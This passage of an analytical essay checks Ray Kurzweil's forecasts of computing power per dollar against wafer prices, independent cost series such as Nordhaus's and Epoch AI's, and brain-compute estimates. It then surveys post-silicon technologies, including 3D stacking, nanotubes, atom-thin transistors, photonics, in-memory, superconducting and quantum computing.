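### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

Denser chips made transistors cheaper as long as silicon stayed near the 25 cents per square millimetre that Moore cited in 2006. Silicon now costs more, mainly because factories have become more expensive. In *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*, Sims reports Gelsinger's estimate that the cost of a modern factory had doubled to about $20 billion in seven or eight years. The consulting firm IBS estimated that a 2-nanometre factory would cost $28 billion, 50 percent more than a 3-nanometre one. If both factories process the same number of wafers and density rises by 15 percent, the factory cost per transistor rises by about 30 percent.

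TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so outsiders have to estimate them. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated that a 7-nanometre wafer cost about $9,300 and a 5-nanometre one about $17,000. Price and logic density both rose 1.8-fold, so the transistors got no cheaper. Press reports have since put N3 wafers at $18,000 to $20,000 and N2 wafers at around $30,000. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so N2 silicon costs about 42 cents per square millimetre, compared with about 13 cents for the 7-nanometre process.

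On these figures, N2's transistors cost 30 to 45 percent more than N3E's. The estimates are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong for N2's transistors to be cheaper. With a density gain of 15 percent, the cost per transistor falls only if the wafer price rises by less than 15 percent, and the reported increase is at least 50 percent. Transistors may have stopped getting cheaper much earlier. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented figures showing that the cost of 100 million logic gates had not fallen since the 28-nanometre process of about 2012.

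TSMC's prices include its profit as well as its costs, and prices for a new process usually fall as yields improve. N2 transistors may well cost less in a few years than they do today, but N3 transistors will have become cheaper too. In 1965, Moore plotted the number of components per chip that minimises the cost of each component. That number no longer rises reliably when a new process arrives.

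Customers still queue for N2 because its chips use less electricity. Suppose a data-centre chip the size of Nvidia's H100 uses 700 watts for four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity costs about $2,000, so cutting its power use by 25 percent saves about $500. If each wafer yields 36 working dies, N2's higher price adds about $300 per chip. The buyer saves about $200 overall, even though each transistor costs more. For a phone or a laptop, which uses a few watts and is idle most of the day, the electricity saving is far too small to cover the higher price.

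## Computing power per dollar, measured against Kurzweil's forecasts

Transistors no longer get reliably cheaper, but Kurzweil's forecasts concern compute per dollar, which designers can raise in other ways. Compute per dollar has doubled about every year and a half, on average, since 1939. His forecasts for 2023 and 2045 also required the doubling time to keep shrinking, and the measurements show little sign of that.

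### The chart of 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil published a new version of his chart. It runs from 1939 to 2023 and shows how many calculations per second one dollar, at 2023 prices, would have bought on the best machine of each date. The first machine is the Z2, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse built with relays. The last is Google's TPU v5e, an AI accelerator, according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay that checks Kurzweil's predictions after twenty years.

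In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) gave the starting value as 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, so a dollar's worth of the Z2 needed about 40 hours for one calculation. He put the Google chip at 130 billion and a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion, and called the total gain 75 quadrillion-fold. That is 56 doublings in 85 years, or about one every 18 months.

Transcripts of his talks often garble these numbers. One, on a page called *Ray Kurzweil*, has compute per dollar falling from 0.00007 in 1939 to 0.00005 today. The correct starting value is almost certainly 0.000007, because dividing half a trillion by that gives 71 quadrillion, close to Kurzweil's total, while dividing by 0.00007 gives only 7 quadrillion. A tenfold error here would change the average doubling time by only about a month.

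The end of the chart is harder to trust. In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil quoted the 75 quadrillion-fold gain together with a final value of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, which would make the gain only 19 quadrillion-fold. The larger gain requires the Nvidia chip's value of half a trillion. He did not name the chip, but that value fits the B200 at a price of $40,000, if he used its advertised speed for 4-bit numbers with zeros skipped. The 135 billion for Google's chip fits the TPU v5e's 8-bit speed of 393 trillion calculations per second at a price of about $3,000. At 8 bits and without skipping zeros, the B200 would reach about 125 billion per dollar, slightly less than Google's chip. If these guesses are right, the last fourfold gain came entirely from counting easier calculations.

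Two other figures in the book can be used to check whether growth in computing power per dollar has accelerated. Kurzweil writes that a dollar now buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, and about 11,200 times as much as in 2005. Combined with the values for 1939 and 2023, these figures give the following doubling times.

| Period | Gain in compute per dollar | Doubling time |
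|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | 12,000-fold | 18 months |
| 1959–2005 | 140 million-fold | 20 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months |

The last row matches Kurzweil's current doubling time of 16 months. But growth was nearly as fast in the 1940s and 1950s. In 2001 he described a curve that bent upward even on a logarithmic chart, as the doubling time fell from three years to one. He now describes a "roughly straight line", which means a constant doubling time. Part of the difference is that he starts the new line in 1939 to compare only programmable computers, which leaves out the slow decades before them.

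The line isn't smooth either. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's review of the book, notes that the best value on the chart hardly changed between 1978 and 1988. In a student essay around 1980, the reviewer had proposed waiting ten years for a computer 100 times as fast before simulating the Earth's geological history. According to the chart, the wait would have been five or six years longer.

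### Jurvetson's longer chart

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, has kept Kurzweil's older chart, which includes early calculators, up to date. By 2024, his version covered 128 years and showed an improvement of about 10^21-fold, or 70 doublings, one every 22 months on average. He calls the trend Moore's Law, although it concerns compute per dollar and begins long before the transistor. He thinks businesses should plan for another 20 years of it.

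Jurvetson colours the recent points by type of chip. He says Intel lost the lead in computing power per dollar to Nvidia's GPUs about 15 years ago, and that chips built only for neural networks have since begun to take over. He sees this as another change of technology within a continuing trend, which is what Kurzweil predicted.

The newest points on Jurvetson's chart measure a narrower ability than the older ones. He notes that thousands of machines lie below the line, including everything Intel has made in those 15 years. People who need an ordinary processor have therefore not had the growth his chart shows. The point at the top right is his prediction for a 2026 chip from the company Mythic, and it assumes that Mythic will move its design from an old 40-nanometre process to a newer one.

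### Other measurements

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known independent estimate of computing power per dollar in 2001. He converted the performance of old and new machines into a standard mixture of additions and multiplications, then compared the cost. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares his results with several others.

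Nordhaus found growth of 55 percent a year since 1940, almost exactly Kurzweil's long-run rate. But growth was below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent from 1980 on. Before 1940, he found a slight decline. A separate series by Luke Muehlhauser and a colleague shows compute per dollar rising about tenfold every 20 years in that period, which means it doubled every six years. Kurzweil had put the doubling time between 1910 and 1950 at three years.

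These results suggest a single large change of pace around 1940, followed by fast and slow periods, rather than a growth rate that kept rising. A smooth curve fitted to the whole century in 2001 would have shown acceleration anyway, because the century began with slow growth and ended with an unusually fast period.

The estimates are not fully independent, because Nordhaus and Muehlhauser both relied largely on data collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a different collection in 2008. They found that computing power per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years when they counted instructions, but every 2.3 years when they counted arithmetic on numbers with decimal fractions.

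The table converts the main estimates to the same units.

| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, best machines | 1939–2023 | 56% | 1.6 years |
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Nordhaus | 1960s and 1970s | Under 30% | Over 2.6 years |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2001 | 80% | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, several series | About 1990–2015 | 78% | 1.2 years |
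| AI Impacts, GPUs | About 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

AI Impacts had found that computing power per dollar grew about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter century. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) then found that the same gain took 10 to 16 years for GPUs. The researchers used launch prices and theoretical speeds from Wikipedia, and checked them against a separate collection of test results, in which computing power per dollar doubled every 3.7 years. They warned that they had searched for errors mainly when a result looked unbelievable, which biases the data towards what they expected.

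Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2023 don't show this slowdown, although it is large enough that it should have ended his trend. Both results can be right, because AI Impacts counted 32-bit arithmetic, which misses most of what Nvidia gained from shorter numbers and matrix instructions.

### What Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI measured what buyers of AI chips actually got for their money. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, its researchers divided the computing performance of all the chips sold by the total price:

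$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}.$$

Here $i$ stands for a type of chip. TPP, or total processing performance, is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The formula adds up all sales, so a chip that accounts for half the spending has half the influence on the result. The data cover 24 chips, with prices in constant 2025 dollars.

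Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

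A period with only one such switch is short for estimating a trend, and the estimated rate depends on where the period starts and ends. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year. Longer comparisons reduce this problem. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

Multiplying by the number of bits makes a large difference. If a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, its score stays the same, but Kurzweil's chart would count this as a doubling. The next table compares different ways of counting for Nvidia's H100, using Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000.

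| What counts as a calculation | Per second | Per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 66 trillion | 2.5 billion |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2,000 trillion | 77 billion |
| 8-bit arithmetic, zeros skipped | 4,000 trillion | 154 billion |
| Epoch AI's bit-operations | 16,000 trillion | 610 billion |

The correct row depends on the user. Shorter numbers are a real improvement for neural networks that work just as well with them. Epoch AI's method doesn't count that improvement, while Kurzweil's chart counts it in full, even though many other programs gain nothing from shorter numbers.

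Computing power per dollar also depends on whether one counts the best chip or the average purchase. Google's TPU v6e reached 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, about two and a half times the average, but received under 3 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025. A chart of the best chips would include it, although most of the money went to Nvidia chips that offered less computing power per dollar.

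Google's lead also comes partly from how the chips were priced. Google builds the TPU mainly for its own data centres, so Epoch AI used the cost of having it made, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue after production costs. If that share applies to the GB300, a comparison at production cost would put the GB300 ahead of the TPU v6e. Competition could therefore increase computing power per dollar up to fourfold, or two doublings, without any progress in chips, though this gain could happen only once.

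Finally, Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip, not the rest of the data centre. If chips make up half the cost of a system and the other half gets no cheaper per unit of computing, doubling the chips' performance per dollar improves the whole system's performance per dollar only 1.33-fold. Epoch AI also uses the chips' theoretical peak speeds.

### The forecast for 2023

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil used his double exponential formula to predict that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. The main text of his 2005 book gives 2025, and a Kurzweil timeline printed by the trade magazine Computerwoche gives 2020.

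Kurzweil's later figure of 130 billion operations per second per dollar comes to 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about 80 times less than the formula predicts for 2023. Prices rose by more than half between 2005 and 2023, so in 2005 dollars the gap is closer to 50-fold. *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. Kurzweil's figure is based on Google's TPU v5e, whose price is an estimate because Google doesn't sell the chip. AMD's RX 7600, an ordinary graphics card for games, gives a similar result. It cost $270 in 2023 and could perform about 21.5 trillion operations per second, which is 8 × 10^13 for $1,000.

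Kurzweil's formula predicted that computing power per dollar would reach its actual 2023 level around 2017, about six years too early. That is a fairly small error for a forecast made 18 years ahead, and most people in 2005 would probably have guessed too low. But the delay was growing, because in 2023 the formula had computing power per dollar doubling every 11 months, while in his own data it was doubling every 16 months.

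The gap is also larger than it appears from these numbers, because the forecast failed even with the TPU v5e, a special-purpose chip. In 2005 Kurzweil saw such chips as a way to beat his schedule. He wrote that they could raise compute per dollar a thousandfold for repetitive work and bring human-level computing forward by about eight years.

Kurzweil did better with supercomputers. His 2005 book predicted that one would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the next decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. But the owner of a supercomputer can always buy more processors, and K cost over a billion dollars, so its speed is weak evidence of how much computing power a fixed sum can buy.

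*Halfway to the Singularity* recounts how volunteers on the forum LessWrong checked Kurzweil's wider predictions and found a similar pattern. They judged 42 percent of his 1999 predictions for 2009 to be true, but only 24 percent of those for 2019. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. He was often right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed.

### Two estimates of the brain

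Kurzweil originally estimated the computing power of one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second. *Will our children become cyborgs?* points out that his 2024 book uses 10^14 instead. By the lower figure, $1,000 bought the computing power of one brain in 2023, as he had forecast, but by the original figure it bought about a hundredth of that.

The new estimate isn't arbitrary. In 2005 Kurzweil had worked out the brain's capacity by scaling up from small regions that researchers could already imitate:

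- Moravec estimated that the image-processing part of the retina does the work of a billion computer instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10^14 for the whole.
- Lloyd Watts, who built models of hearing, needed 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. At least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons do this work, which again gives about 10^14.
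- A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, needed 10^8 calculations per second. For 100 billion neurons, this gives 10^15.

He then chose 10^16 to be cautious. The figure in the 2024 book is the low end of his original range, without that safety margin. He had included the margin because nobody knew how well the small regions represented the whole brain, and this is still uncertain. The retina and the hearing system do fixed jobs, whereas a region that learns or plans may need far more computation per gram of tissue.

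The same appendix also gives a much higher estimate of 10^19, for a simulation that copies the detailed behaviour of every connection:

$$10^{11}\ \text{neurons} \times 10^{3}\ \text{connections} \times 10^{2}\ \text{signals per second} \times 10^{3}\ \text{calculations} = 10^{19}.$$

The lowest and highest estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100,000. At the 16-month doubling time in Kurzweil's 2024 book, that gap shifts the date when a brain's worth of computing will cost $1,000 by 22 years. A forecast of that date therefore depends at least as much on the estimate of the brain's computing power as on the trend in chips.

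In his TED talk, Kurzweil recalled that in 1999 he had expected human-level AI to need about a trillion calculations per second, and had therefore predicted it for 2029. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his chart, that is 10^15 for $1,000. Compute per dollar would reach that level around 2028 if it grew from its 2023 value at Epoch AI's rate. But his 2001 essay had put the brain at 2 × 10^16, twenty times more, so the figure in the talk makes the old forecast look better than it was.

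### The forecast for 2045

Kurzweil placed the Singularity in 2045 by comparing the capacity of machines with that of all human brains. Ten billion brains, each performing 10^16 calculations per second, would together perform 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy that much capacity in the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, because $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000.

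AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* describes the method as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much computing power it would take to transform society. Kurzweil never explained why the threshold should be a billion rather than, say, a million. His formula gives only about 2 × 10^24 for 2045, the date he chose, and, as the appendix states, doesn't reach 10^26 until around 2049.

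Getting from 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 39.5 doublings in 22 years, or one every 6.7 months. No series in the comparison above has doubled nearly that fast. The next table shows what slower rates would produce.

| Doubling time | Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045 | Year it reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 months, as the forecast requires | 10^26 | 2045 |
| 16 months, Kurzweil's current figure | 1.2 × 10^19 | 2076 |
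| 1.7 years, Epoch AI | 10^18 | 2090 |
| 3 years, the faster end for GPUs in 2011–2017 | 2 × 10^16 | 2141 |

At Epoch AI's rate, compute per dollar in 2045 would be one hundred-millionth of Kurzweil's figure. *Halfway to the Singularity* forecasts an even lower figure, between 10^15 and 10^16. That would require compute per dollar to double only every 3.5 to 7.5 years, so the essay assumes that recent progress in AI chips will not last.

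Great changes could still come by 2045 even if computing power per dollar falls this far short of the forecast. If $1,000 bought 10^18 calculations per second and the world spent $1 trillion a year, it would add ten times the capacity of all human brains every year by the old estimate, and a thousand times by the new one. Whether that transforms society depends much more on software than on the shortfall in computing power.

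A steady doubling time undermines one of Kurzweil's favourite replies to critics. In 2005 he wrote that underestimating the brain a thousandfold would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, and underestimating it a billionfold would delay it by about 21. Those short delays assume that computing power per dollar will double in well under a year by the 2040s. If it doubles every 1.7 years instead, the delays would be 17 and 51 years.

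### Installed compute

The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a report in the Croatian computing magazine Mreža. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 requires almost the same growth rate, but in compute per dollar rather than total capacity. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of the total. The estimate relies on company accounts and analysts' reports, and the data for makers other than Nvidia and Google begin only in 2024.

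Most of the growth in AI computing power sold each quarter comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, sixteen times as much. Over the same period, the computing power each dollar bought rose 2.5 times. Together, these increases raised the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings, and spending accounts for four of those doublings.

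Cheaper computing could explain nearly all of the growth in the world's computing capacity between 1986 and 2007. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that capacity grew 42-fold in the first seven years, 81-fold in the next seven and 130-fold in the last seven, or between 71 and 100 percent a year. Nordhaus found that compute per dollar grew by about 80 percent a year for much of that time.

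Spending on AI chips can't keep growing at this pace for long. At the end of 2025, chips were selling at a rate of $240 billion a year. If compute per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, spending has to grow about 2.2-fold a year to keep total capacity rising 3.3-fold. At that rate, spending would exceed the output of the world economy in about eight years. Once spending levels off, installed compute will eventually grow only about as fast as compute per dollar.

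Installed compute matters more than compute per dollar for the progress of AI in the next few years. But growth in installed compute only weakly supports Kurzweil's forecasts, which are about how much computing power a fixed sum will buy.

### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before a memory shortage made some computing more expensive. AI data centres need large amounts of memory, and manufacturers could not expand production quickly enough. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory chips would rise by more than half in one quarter. That month Amazon raised the price of reserving some of its Nvidia servers by about 15 percent, although the rent for a given chip normally falls as newer ones arrive.

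Price increases of this size delay the trend by months. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's price and then doubles in price, the server costs 20 percent more. At a growth rate of 49 percent a year, buyers lose five or six months of progress. Amazon's increase set its customers back about four months.

Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's charts include only machines that set a new record, so a year in which computing becomes more expensive appears only as a wider gap between two points.

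## What could replace silicon transistors, and the physical limits

Compute per dollar has kept growing since 2012 mainly because designers found better ways to use silicon transistors, whereas Kurzweil had expected a different kind of device to replace them. In 2002 he predicted that computing would move into the third dimension in 10 or 15 years. Kurzweil (2007) expected a nanotube-based circuit to reach the market the following year, but nobody sells a nanotube processor today.

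His timing was right for storage, though. Samsung began mass production of flash memory with 24 layers of cells in 2013, and some flash chips now have more than 300. Layers suit flash memory because the chip reads or writes only a small fraction of its cells at a time and so produces little heat. Logic circuits are much harder to stack because they switch billions of times a second all over the chip.

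### Logic and memory in layers

Manufacturers already bond finished chips on top of each other, but the connections are coarse and few. A monolithic 3D chip avoids this because the factory builds each layer directly on the one below. But making good silicon transistors takes around 1,000 °C, which would ruin the wiring underneath, so the upper layers need transistors that a factory can make at about 400 °C. Transistors with carbon nanotube channels meet this condition.

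In December 2025, engineers from four American universities presented a chip of this kind made by SkyWater, a US contract manufacturer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports that the factory added nanotube transistors and resistive memory above silicon transistors at no more than 415 °C. The chip read data and calculated four times as fast as a flat design of the same area. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) adds that simulated versions with more layers were up to twelve times as fast on AI tasks.

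The researchers also see a path to improving the energy-delay product, which is energy multiplied by running time, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This factor combines both gains, so a chip that uses a tenth of the energy and takes a tenth of the time already reaches 100.

The fourfold gain was measured, but SkyWater used 90- and 130-nanometre processes, and Intel was already selling 90-nanometre processors in 2004. The flat design in the comparison was equally old, so the result doesn't show that a layered chip can beat a current one. Development has also been slow. IEEE Spectrum's *First 3D nanotube and RRAM ICs come out of foundry* reports that Max Shulaker of MIT held up a wafer with the same two upper-layer devices at a military research meeting in 2019, six years before the gain in speed was measured.

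### Why heat limits the number of layers

Every extra layer of logic adds heat, but the surface that a heatsink can cool stays the same size. Suppose that $n$ identical layers each give off heat $q$ per unit of area, and that all of it leaves through one side. The layer farthest from the heatsink is then warmer than the coolant by

$$\Delta T = n\,q\,R_{\text{sink}} + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,q\,R_{\text{layer}},$$

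where $R_{\text{sink}}$ is the thermal resistance of the heatsink and $R_{\text{layer}}$ that of one layer. The heatsink's share of the warming grows in proportion to the number of layers. The layers' own share grows roughly with the square of that number, because heat from the far layers has to cross all the others.

Nvidia's H100 chip releases 700 watts of heat through an area of 814 square millimetres. Ten such chips stacked in layers would release 7,000 watts through the same area, so if one layer ran 40 degrees hotter than its coolant, ten would run at least 400 degrees hotter. Engineers could pump coolant through channels inside the silicon, but so far only niche devices such as particle detectors do this, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *3D Computing*.

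A better heatsink solves only part of the problem. *The Future of Cooling 3D ICs*, a set of slides on simulations by Rich, Demirel and colleagues, assumes an excellent heatsink in which the coolant boils. Even then, a stack of just four AI accelerator layers resisted the flow of heat eight times as much as the heatsink did, mainly because the insulation between the wires conducts heat very poorly. Three layers stayed below the usual limit of 125 °C, while twelve would have run 251 °C hotter than their surroundings.

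The formula roughly reproduces that limit. If nearly all of the 251 degrees comes from the layers themselves, four layers would warm by about 23 degrees before counting the heatsink. The simulated surroundings were at 100 °C, so the temperature could rise by only 25 degrees.

Rich and colleagues propose replacing some of the insulation with a thin film of diamond, which conducts heat about 500 times better, and adding metal columns that carry heat to the heatsink. In their test, a heater 30 micrometres across running at a tenth of a watt reached 304 °C on ordinary silicon dioxide but only 48 °C with the diamond and columns. In simulations based on these measurements, twelve layers ran 24 degrees above their surroundings. Nobody has yet built a twelve-layer processor this way, and going from three layers to twelve would be a one-time gain of two doublings.

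Stacking memory on top of a processor also causes heat problems, although memory gives off less heat than logic. Bits&Chips' *Imec halves peak temperatures in 3D HBM-on-GPU AI chips* describes a study of GPUs with memory directly above them, which would fit up to four GPUs in the space of one package. Without countermeasures, the GPUs reached 141.7 °C. Imec lowered this to 70.8 °C, partly by cooling both sides and halving the clock speed. The slower clock reduced performance by 28 percent, but the package still did more work per unit area than today's side-by-side arrangement.

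### Nanotubes and atom-thin sheets

A carbon nanotube is about a nanometre across. Electrons pass through it with few collisions, and a transistor's gate can control such a thin channel well even when the channel is short. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University value nanotube transistors for their good performance at low voltages, where silicon transistors work poorly.

The main obstacle to carbon nanotube transistors is purity. About a third of the tubes in an ordinary batch conduct like metal and never switch off, so manufacturers have to remove them and align the rest with even spacing. Even if only one tube in a million were metallic, a chip with 10 billion transistors of five tubes each would still have about 50,000 faulty transistors.

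Other researchers make the channel from molybdenum disulfide, which forms sheets three atoms thick. A single sheet has the same thickness everywhere, which avoids the problem of uneven thickness in very thin silicon.

The most convincing demonstration came from imec, TSMC and the machine maker ASML. James (2026) reported in June, in *Post-silicon era gets closer*, that they had made both n-type and p-type transistors from atom-thin materials on a standard 300-millimetre wafer with ordinary production tools. The transistors were 50 nanometres apart, close to the 48 nanometres of today's 2-nanometre silicon processes, and 94 percent of them worked.

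A success rate of 94 percent per transistor is high for a laboratory but far too low for a commercial product. If faults occur independently, a memory cell with six transistors works 69 percent of the time, and a circuit with 100 transistors only 0.2 percent of the time. Silicon makers had overcome the same problem by 1965, so it need not be permanent, but today's processors need billions of working transistors.

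The largest atom-thin processor is more complete but far behind in speed. *WUJI*, from Fudan University in Shanghai, runs standard 32-bit instructions on 5,900 transistors, according to *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*. Earlier circuits of this type had a few hundred at most. Zhou (2026), in *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip*, praises its very low power consumption. It drew 0.43 milliwatts but ran at only 1 kilohertz, so each clock cycle used 0.43 microjoules. An H100 can do about 600,000 calculations on 16-bit numbers with that energy.

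A company founded by one of the researchers has set up a demonstration line. Zhou says it aims to match a 90-nanometre silicon process in 2026, 28 nanometres in 2027, and 5 or even 3 nanometres in 2028. Silicon manufacturers took about 18 years to get from 90 nanometres to 3. The company can copy some of their methods, but doing it in two years would be extraordinarily fast.

Three problems hinder mass production, and researchers have made progress on at least two of them. Metal contacts pass current poorly into such thin sheets, and *A Valuable and Low‑Budget Process Scheme of Equivalized 1 nm Technology Node* lists this contact resistance among the gaps between simulated and real performance. Gate insulators also grow unevenly on the sheets, which slows the electrons beneath. DonanımHaber's *Araştırmacılar, 2D yarı iletkenlerde önemli bir darboğazı aşmayı başardı* reports that a Taiwanese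 team that included TSMC researchers first deposited 0.42 nanometres of aluminium oxide, on which the usual hafnium oxide grew evenly. Finally, engineers feared that damaged edges would spoil narrow channels. According to ETN's *Ruotsalaistutkijat kavensivat transistorikanavan 25 nanometriin*, researchers at Stanford and at Chalmers in Sweden found that channels 25 nanometres wide worked as well as much wider ones.

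### Calculating with light

Light-based processors replace the multiplication circuits of an AI accelerator. The brightness of a beam represents a number, and an optical component multiplies that number by a weight by letting through an adjustable share of the light. A detector adds up the results by collecting several beams. The light doesn't have to charge a wire as it travels, and beams of different colours can use the same path at the same time.

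In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a processor that used light to run standard image recognition and language models. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100, a silicon chip that went on sale three years earlier.

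Calculating with light takes little energy, but most of the work around it is electronic. Light beams normally pass through each other unchanged, so one beam can't easily switch another, and there is no compact way to store light. The processor therefore has to convert numbers from electrical signals to light and back for every layer of a neural network. Optical components also can't shrink much below the wavelength of the light, which is over a micrometre in most such chips. Light is much closer to wide use for carrying data between chips, where it replaces long copper wires while transistors still do the arithmetic.

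### Calculating inside memory

Analog in-memory computing avoids fetching a neural network's weights, which can take far more energy than multiplying them. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance $G$ of a memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage $V_j$ to each cell in a column, each passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents add up in the shared wire:

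$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\,V_j.$$

This is the same sum that an artificial neuron needs, and the column produces it in one step. Resistive memory suits the task because voltage pulses can set a cell to several levels of conductance. *A Rapid-prototyping CMOS-RRAM Integration Strategy* (2025) also lists fast switching, low power and compatibility with the upper layers of silicon chips among the memory's advantages. The Mythic chip that Jurvetson predicts will top his chart also calculates inside memory.

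Low precision is the main weakness. Conductances vary from cell to cell and drift over time, and an error of 1 percent leaves only six or seven reliable bits. The chip also has to convert each analog current into a digital number, which can use up much of the energy saved by analog computing. In October 2025 a team at Peking University reported a way to get 24-bit precision from resistive memory chips by calculating a rough answer and then correcting it repeatedly. The team solved equations with 16-by-16 matrices, while a language model's matrices have thousands of rows and columns. A bank's database needs exact sums, but a neural network that tolerates errors can work without such corrections, so it is the most likely first use.

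### Superconducting logic

Some metals, called superconductors, lose all electrical resistance when very cold. Two superconductors with a thin barrier between them form a Josephson junction. Current crosses the barrier without voltage until it exceeds a critical value, and then the junction produces a voltage pulse that lasts about a picosecond. A pulse can represent 1, and no pulse can represent 0.

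The energy of a pulse is about the critical current times a constant of nature, $2.07 \times 10^{-15}$ volt-seconds. For a typical current of 0.1 milliamperes, this is $2 \times 10^{-19}$ joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching an ordinary logic gate takes $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-13}$ joules, at least 500 times more.

Cooling cancels much of this advantage. The circuits work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where even an ideal refrigerator uses 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat. Real ones use several hundred. If a refrigerator uses 500 joules, the total rises to $10^{-16}$ joules per pulse, the same as for the most efficient silicon gates.

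Superconducting chips also have few components. In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit processor with about 20,000 junctions, and estimated that the design could be 80 times as efficient as silicon, including cooling. Its junctions switch gradually, which wastes less energy than a full pulse. But the junctions and the coils between them measure around a micrometre, so they take up far more room than transistors, and no one has a superconducting memory as dense as silicon's. Large data centres could afford the refrigeration these chips need, but it would be impractical in a phone.

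### What quantum computers speed up

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ numbers, called amplitudes, and one operation can change all of them. But measuring the qubits gives only one $n$-bit result at random, with a probability that depends on its amplitude, so a useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce. Researchers know how to do this only for certain kinds of problem.

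Peter Shor found the best-known example in 1994, an algorithm for factoring large numbers that would break widely used encryption. It works by finding how often a pattern repeats. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the pattern's length in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can make the amplitudes reinforce each other at values that reveal this length.

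Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm works on any search, but the speedup is much smaller. An ordinary computer looking for one item among $N$ has to try about $N/2$ on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$ steps, or roughly 785,000 for a trillion items.

Each step is slow, however, because the machine has to correct errors constantly. If a step takes a millisecond and a GPU can check a trillion items per second, the quantum computer is faster only for searches that would take the GPU more than a week.

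In October 2025 Google reported that 65 qubits of its Willow chip had carried out a physics simulation about 13,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer could. Simulating quantum systems is a natural use for quantum computers, and the result is little evidence of their speed on other tasks. Earlier that year Craig Gidney, also of Google, estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take less than a week on a machine with just under a million qubits, compared with Willow's 105.

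Even a million good qubits would not replace an AI accelerator. A neural network multiplies billions of stored weights, and a quantum computer would first have to load them, which takes about as long as reading them on an ordinary machine. Most software also processes large amounts of data, with no hidden pattern that interference could pick out. A quantum computer would therefore work alongside ordinary processors. Kurzweil named quantum states among his candidates for the sixth paradigm, but faster factoring does not raise compute per dollar in general.

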